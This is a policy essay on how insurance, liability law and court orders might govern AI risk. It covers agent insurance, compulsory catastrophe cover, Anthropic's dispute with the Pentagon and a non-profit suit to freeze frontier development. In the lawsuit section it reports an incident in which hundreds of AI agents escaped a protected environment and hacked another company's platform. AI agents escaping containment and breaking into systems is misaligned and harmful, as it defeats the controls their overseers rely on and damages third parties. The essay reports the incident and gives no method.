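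*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a plan for a larger market and argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030. It was written by insurers, academics and AI researchers, including some who work at Anthropic and OpenAI and several at Trout's company.

The plan assumes that past claims will never be a good guide, because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every few months. Insurers would test each system before covering it and use the results in place of accident records. The plan has eight parts: shared data on incidents, models of large disasters, safety standards, clearer contracts, assessment of customers, pricing, monitoring, and the handling of claims. This kind of cooperation has precedents. Fire insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment.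 In the 1980s, American anaesthetists began to study insurers' files of malpractice claims, and their findings helped reduce deaths during surgery.

Each insurer would rather use such data than pay to collect it, so the plan depends on competitors cooperating. It also leaves a large gap in coverage, because Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at the company that made the underlying model. More than 80% of business systems depend on only three such companies, so this would leave out the accidents that a frontier developer is best placed to prevent. To cover these accidents, they suggest a separate mutual insurer for developers, with government support for the largest losses.

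### Warning or withdrawal

Tech Policy Press presents insurers' reluctance to cover AI as pressure for safety. If a company can't insure its use of AI, it may use AI more cautiously or demand more from its suppliers. This argument has some merit, because excluding AI from coverage removes moral hazard, at least for a company that could pay for the harm it does.

Gregory Allen is more pessimistic in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He describes the exclusions as regulation "by withdrawal". In earlier industries, he argues, insurers eventually told companies what they had to do to get cover. Most AI exclusions include no such conditions. His main worry is that businesses will stop adopting AI, because many of them regard an activity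 they can't insure as forbidden.

Allen's reading fits the exclusions better. Insurers spread multi-factor authentication by selling cover to companies that adopted it, not by refusing to cover hacking. A builder whose policy excludes AI gains nothing by choosing a safer model, because the exclusion applies to every model. Many builders may not know about the exclusion. A warning also does not compensate the victims of a small company that cannot pay.

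The pressure also does not easily reach frontier developers. A business worried about its own liability could ask the developer to share it, but OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months. According to CSIS, other developers offer similar terms, and even large customers have little power to change them because there are few suppliers. Developers do make an exception to these caps for copyright claims.

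However, Allen's fear that AI adoption will stall looks premature. Rosanes cites a survey in which 38% of building contractors said AI was measurably affecting their business, up from 17% a year earlier, while exclusions were spreading through their industry. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They expect specialist cover to grow as cyber insurance did, into a business worth $16.5 billion a year in the United States.

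Abraham, with Schwarcz, also doubted that insurers make good regulators. The two opinions are consistent, because cyber insurance became widely available without making most companies much more secure. Plentiful AI insurance would help victims get paid, but it would make AI safer only if insurers inspected what they covered.

To make inspection easier, Allen recommends that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, paid for his research. Connecticut has passed a law to try the idea from July 2027. Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, as banks did with the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the inspectors and bar them from owning shares in the companies they check. That removes one conflict of interest,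 but an inspector who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. An insurer has more reason to be strict, since it pays if the inspection misses something.

### Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance

Trout doubts that insurers will take on catastrophic AI risks voluntarily, or that overconfident developers will buy enough cover. He therefore proposes a law requiring the few frontier developers to insure against catastrophic accidents that hurt third parties. Each would need cover of about $2 billion or more, and the insurer could not exclude harm from causes such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure.

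The law would leave out everyday errors, which customers already punish. Trout argues that a broader requirement, with only $100 million of cover, would do little good. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes if they could, and learn about the risk from claims. Learning from claims can work for small losses, but one catastrophe could bankrupt the insurer.

Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer owned entirely by the company it insures. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting them up. When a developer pays a premium to its captive, the money stays within the corporate group. An overconfident developer would then be relying on its own estimate of the risk.

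Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage AI developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint insurer if the developers did not. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want the others to be careful. The mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, who understand the models better than any insurer.

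Some evidence suggests that compulsory cover can remove the worst operators. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee for environmental damage. He found that about 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, and that pollution fell sharply. Output from the largest producers did not change. Frontier AI developers are more like these large producers, so the main benefit seen in Texas would probably be smaller in AI.

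The nuclear comparison has a weakness too. When American utilities set up their inspectorate, most of them sold electricity in separate territories and risked little by letting each other's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. A mutual would need inspectors that all its members trusted to keep secrets, and competition law might restrict what its members could agree on.

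Allen also notes that there are about a hundred American reactors, in known places, and an accident at one is a single event, while a faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once. This is a stronger objection to insuring everyone who uses AI than to Trout's plan, which covers only a few developers. But even those developers could face many claims at once that would be hard to trace to a single fault.

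### The price of a catastrophe

The most serious objection is that nobody knows what the premium should be. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have even more trouble assessing AI than computer security. Trout admits the difficulty but answers that insurers could still base premiums on how widely a developer's models are used. This would give developers a reason to release dangerous systems less widely, even if it did not reward more careful developers. He adds that insurers can require specific safeguards when they cannot price them, and that a government agency would face the same uncertainty.

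The premium alone might not change a developer's behaviour much. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which is at most about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A discount for good behaviour would be smaller than that, and probably worth less to a leading developer than releasing a model a few weeks earlier.

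An insurer's power would come mainly from its right to refuse coverage. If developers need insurance to operate legally, an insurer can stop them by withholding it, much as a licensing authority could.

Even then, the insurer would have little at stake in the worst disasters. The earlier example had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, or $1 billion of expected harm. An insurer that owes at most $2 billion expects to pay only $200,000 for that risk. Trout thinks that beyond some level, more cover would not make anyone much more careful. This is plausible if the precautions that prevent a $2 billion accident also prevent the larger disaster. If preventing the larger disaster requires separate precautions, the insurer has almost no financial reason to demand them.

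### Lobbying and the place of government

Insurers that had to cover AI catastrophes might also try to reduce their costs by lobbying for lower damages or narrower liability. Trout replies that lawyers who represent injured people lobby for the opposite, and that courts sometimes award more when they know a defendant has insurance. He also cites a study of changes to American injury law in the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. But a mutual would belong to the AI developers, who have their own reasons to oppose liability and plenty of money to spend on lobbying.

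Insurance could also become an excuse for governments to do nothing. Trout takes this seriously, but says that private and public regulation can support each other, as they did in nuclear power.

Cyber insurance is the strongest evidence for the objection. California required companies to report stolen personal data in 2002, but Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay on officials' hope that insurers would collect the information themselves. They want governments to act now by requiring AI companies to report incidents and test their systems. Allen and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* place much more faith in insurers, but they also call for a law requiring developers to report severe incidents, because insurers cannot price a risk that companies are free to hide.

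## Wrongs for which no one can sue

Many of the things people want AI companies to refuse to do would give nobody a claim that a court could hear or an insurer could price. Sometimes nobody has been injured yet. In other cases, the law deliberately permits the harm, or the victim has no right to sue. Some of these gaps matter more than others.

### Risks that cause no harm

Suppose a developer releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 billion of damage, and nothing happens. The developer has exposed everyone to a danger without asking them, but generally owes them nothing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The US Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to businesses could claim damages in federal court. The other 6,332 could not, because the false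 alerts had never left the company's files.

This gap need not weaken deterrence. Before the release, the developer does not know whether an accident will happen, so liability for a $10 billion accident already gives it an expected cost of $10 million. Also charging developers whose releases cause no accident would make them pay twice for the same risk. Liability therefore deters here, as long as victims can prove their claims and collect.

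But a promise to compensate victims does not give anyone a say in whether to take the risk. Someone who thinks it wrong to risk strangers' lives without their consent will object even if the developer can pay.

### Jobs lost to competition

In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a man who had opened a rival school. They had charged 40 pence a quarter and could now get only 12. The judges accepted that the masters had lost money but held that they had no case, because the newcomer had done nothing unlawful by teaching. Courts still follow this rule, so a translator who loses clients to an AI model cannot sue its developer merely for competing.

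The rule that a developer owes nothing to the workers its product displaces has an economic justification. Suppose clients who paid a translator $50,000 a year now pay a developer $2,000 for equally good work, and the translator finds another job at $30,000. The translator loses $20,000 a year, but the clients save $48,000. If the developer had to compensate the translator, it would have to charge $22,000 or withdraw the service, even though the change makes people richer overall. Pollution is different because when it damages someone's lungs, no one else gains what that person loses.

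The clients' gain does not help the translator, and a job can be worth more to someone than its wages. Governments can use taxes and unemployment benefits to transfer some of the gain to those who lose out. A company could also decide not to sell systems that replace workers, but neither courts nor insurers would give it a reason to.

### Possible harm to AI systems

Some philosophers think AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, now or in future. If they do, mistreating them could be a serious wrong, but they could not sue. American courts have been unreceptive even to claims brought on behalf of animals. In 2018 a federal appeals court dismissed a copyright claim for Naruto, a macaque that had taken photographs with a photographer's camera. In 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to treat an elephant at the Bronx Zoo as a person with a right to seek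 release. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

Animals have some protection, because prosecutors can enforce laws against cruelty without waiting for the victim to complain. No comparable law protects AI systems. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution for the models' welfare, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. If AI systems could sue, a court would still have to decide whether the harm was real, and then set damages without any market or medical evidence.

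### Lawful surveillance and weapons

American police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar data from brokers without a warrant. An AI model could combine millions of these records, more than officials could ever read themselves, into a profile of almost anyone.

People who suspect the government of spying on them have difficulty suing because they cannot prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law, by five votes to four, because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. Even someone with proof would have no claim against the government or the company that supplied the AI if the surveillance was lawful.

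Military suppliers have further protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a father sued the maker of a Marine Corps helicopter after his son drowned in a crash. He said the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. The warning requirement gives contractors a reason to report dangers. A developer that sells the military its ordinary commercial model might not meet the approval requirement, since no official approved the design.

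Claims are even harder to win when the harm happens in combat. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Families sued the US government and companies that built the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims, reasoning that in wartime nobody owes a duty of care to the people they are attacking. An AI system that misidentified a target could kill civilians in a similar way. The maker of a weapon that works as ordered faces little liability, though contractors have a weaker defence if they did something the military had not authorised.

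### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic insisted on keeping two uses of Claude off-limits, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The weapons exclusion was largely a precaution. Dario Amodei said that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, but he left open that such weapons might one day be needed. The surveillance exclusion was closer to an ethical limit. He argued that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible.

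In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. President Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to stop using them.

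The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one of the laws, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases, sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the wider ban on 26 March while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". As a result, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, Anthropic could still work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude, but not in their work for the Pentagon.

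The final rulings conflicted too. In August the California court found that the designation it reviewed was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of the danger.

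On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that it also warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

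The government has a reasonable argument that elected leaders, not a software supplier, should decide how to defend the country. Milton Friedman objected on similar grounds to executives who make public policy with other people's money. But he also thought owners could follow their own consciences, and a government that dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere. Hegseth went further by stopping other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

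This made the limit far more expensive than the business Anthropic had turned down. The $200 million contract was worth little more than one day of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but in March its executives told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. A large customer can punish restraint as well as reward it, and this one also had the powers of a government.

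### Who gained from the refusal

Anthropic's rivals took the work it had refused. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said it shared Anthropic's objections to domestic mass surveillance and to weapons without human control, but accepted language allowing use for all lawful purposes. After criticism, Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Musk's xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance the year before. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not deprive the military of advanced AI, though it may have led OpenAI to ask for more protections than it otherwise would have.

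Some consumers rewarded Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. The market researcher Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that day as the day before. But switching between free apps costs nothing, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Its revenue kept growing quickly through the autumn, so it could survive the penalty. Nobody can say how much of the growth came from customers who admired the refusal rather than wanted a better coding tool.

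### A suit to halt development

In November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, trying to stop a danger before it injured anyone. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want one order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best on the day of the filing, and another barring them from having AI autonomously conduct or direct research into such systems.

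The non-profits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets courts order companies to stop them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with a July incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform, then quotes leaders of the companies being sued on the risk of catastrophe. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, from deploying systems that hack other people's computers to developing superintelligence. The non-profits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an interference with the health, safety or property of the community at large.

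This law suits a wrong without an injured claimant better than most laws do, because private plaintiffs cannot use it to win damages and the federal rule from the TransUnion case does not bind California's courts. But it still requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice. The plaintiffs in this case say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

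California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, it held that money an organisation spends to counter an unlawful practice is "lost" as a result of that practice, if the organisation was defending a genuine mission it already had and the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit, according to a passage quoted by the law firm GMSR. The AI companies may reply that a group founded to campaign about AI would have done the same work anyway.

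A more serious obstacle is that an order to stop building more capable models would go well beyond the misconduct. Breaking into computers is already illegal, so a court could well order the companies to contain their agents during tests, but no statute forbids them to build a more capable model. Californian courts can also decline to settle complex questions of economic policy under the Unfair Competition Law and leave them to the legislature. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) advises that in copyright cases, narrow restrictions may be easier to win than a broad order to stop training, because judges may not want to regulate a new industry before hearing the full case.

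Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the argument for this particular order much weaker. He objects that the complaint treats incomplete understanding of AI as inability to control it, although people also use aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly. The order would also be hard to apply, because a new model might be better at chemistry and worse at hacking, and the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable".

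Florida made a narrower request in September, when it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida's filing, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI was also dealing with publicity about its agents' break-ins.

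### An order to stop and a bill for damages

In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), the courts had to choose between the two remedies. Neighbours of a cement plant near Albany, New York, sued over its dust and vibration. The plant had cost more than $45 million, and the trial court put the neighbours' permanent loss at $185,000. New York's highest court let the plant keep running if the company paid that loss. This made economic sense because an unconditional order to close would have let the neighbours demand millions for permission to reopen. Judge Jasen objected in dissent that the court was "licensing a continuing wrong".

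Damages leave the decision to the company, which can go ahead if it expects to earn more than it pays. An order to stop takes that choice away, however profitable the activity is. The judge does not have to estimate the harm in money, and the order works even against a company that could never pay for a disaster. But a mistaken order can stop even the most valuable projects, which would still go ahead if a judge set damages somewhat too high.

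An order against all five AI companies would also address the race between them, because none would fall behind the others by obeying. Developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could still catch up. The companies cannot easily arrange such a halt themselves. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. Companies that stop under a court order are much less exposed to that accusation.

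### When a fine becomes a price

A price can also weaken a moral rule that people already follow. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Six of the centres then began fining parents 10 shekels (less than $3) each time they were more than ten minutes late. The other four never introduced a fine.

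Over the following weeks, late pickups roughly doubled at the six centres and hardly changed at the other four. The six centres abolished the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had under the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had previously felt they were imposing on the teacher's generosity, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. They used the phrase "once a commodity, always a commodity" to sum up the lasting effect.

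They also offered an explanation that does not involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. When the centre introduced a small fine, they learned that nothing worse would happen. If so, the study is evidence against following vague threats with weak penalties, and we can learn less from it about moral rules.

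Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner argued in *Freakonomics* (2005) that the fine was too low. It was under 1% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and a high enough fine would surely have brought parents in on time. Ten centres in one city are also a small sample. But the effect has appeared elsewhere, including among organisations. In Norway, some local authorities had to pay when patients were ready to leave hospital but the authority had not arranged care for them. Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues found in *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* (2010) that patients stayed longer where authorities faced these charges.

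Employees of an AI company may stop asking whether they should release something and ask only whether the company has budgeted for the lawsuits. This danger matters most where damages are small or unlikely, as they are for surveillance. Putting a price on harm can have this effect only if the company had scruples to begin with.

### Prices and condemnation

People do not always treat a payment as permission, and how they understand a charge can matter more than its size. In 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, Ireland introduced a 15-cent tax on plastic shopping bags. The average person's use fell from an estimated 328 bags a year to 21. The tax was tiny, like the fine in Haifa, but the campaign had presented the bags as something to avoid, and carrying one soon became embarrassing.

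Courts can express disapproval through punitive damages. When the Supreme Court reviews such an award, it gives the most weight to how blameworthy the defendant was. The award against Ford in the Grimshaw case was small compared with the company's profits, but it marked Ford's conduct as wrong and not just expensive. A court order to stop the conduct can also express disapproval, because a company that defies it is in contempt of court even if it compensates the victims.

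This is a problem for Gabriel Weil's plan to award punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness. The plan would make the damages a more accurate price, but they would carry much less condemnation because a punitive award would no longer show that the developer had behaved badly.

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the law professor Robert Cooter defined a price as a payment for doing something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something it forbids. He argued that lawmakers should set a price when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is right, and forbid the activity when they know what people ought to do but cannot measure the harm of doing otherwise. The exact size of a sanction then matters little. If breaking a rule earns a company $100 million, a penalty of either $500 million or $1 billion will deter it, as long as the company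 expects to get caught.

Under this test, the law should set a price for ordinary AI accidents but prohibit mass surveillance, because nobody can put a dollar figure on the harm to a society when people know that the government may be watching everyone. But the government would have to pass that prohibition and enforce it against itself, and in its dispute with Anthropic it was demanding the right to use the company's AI for any lawful purpose.
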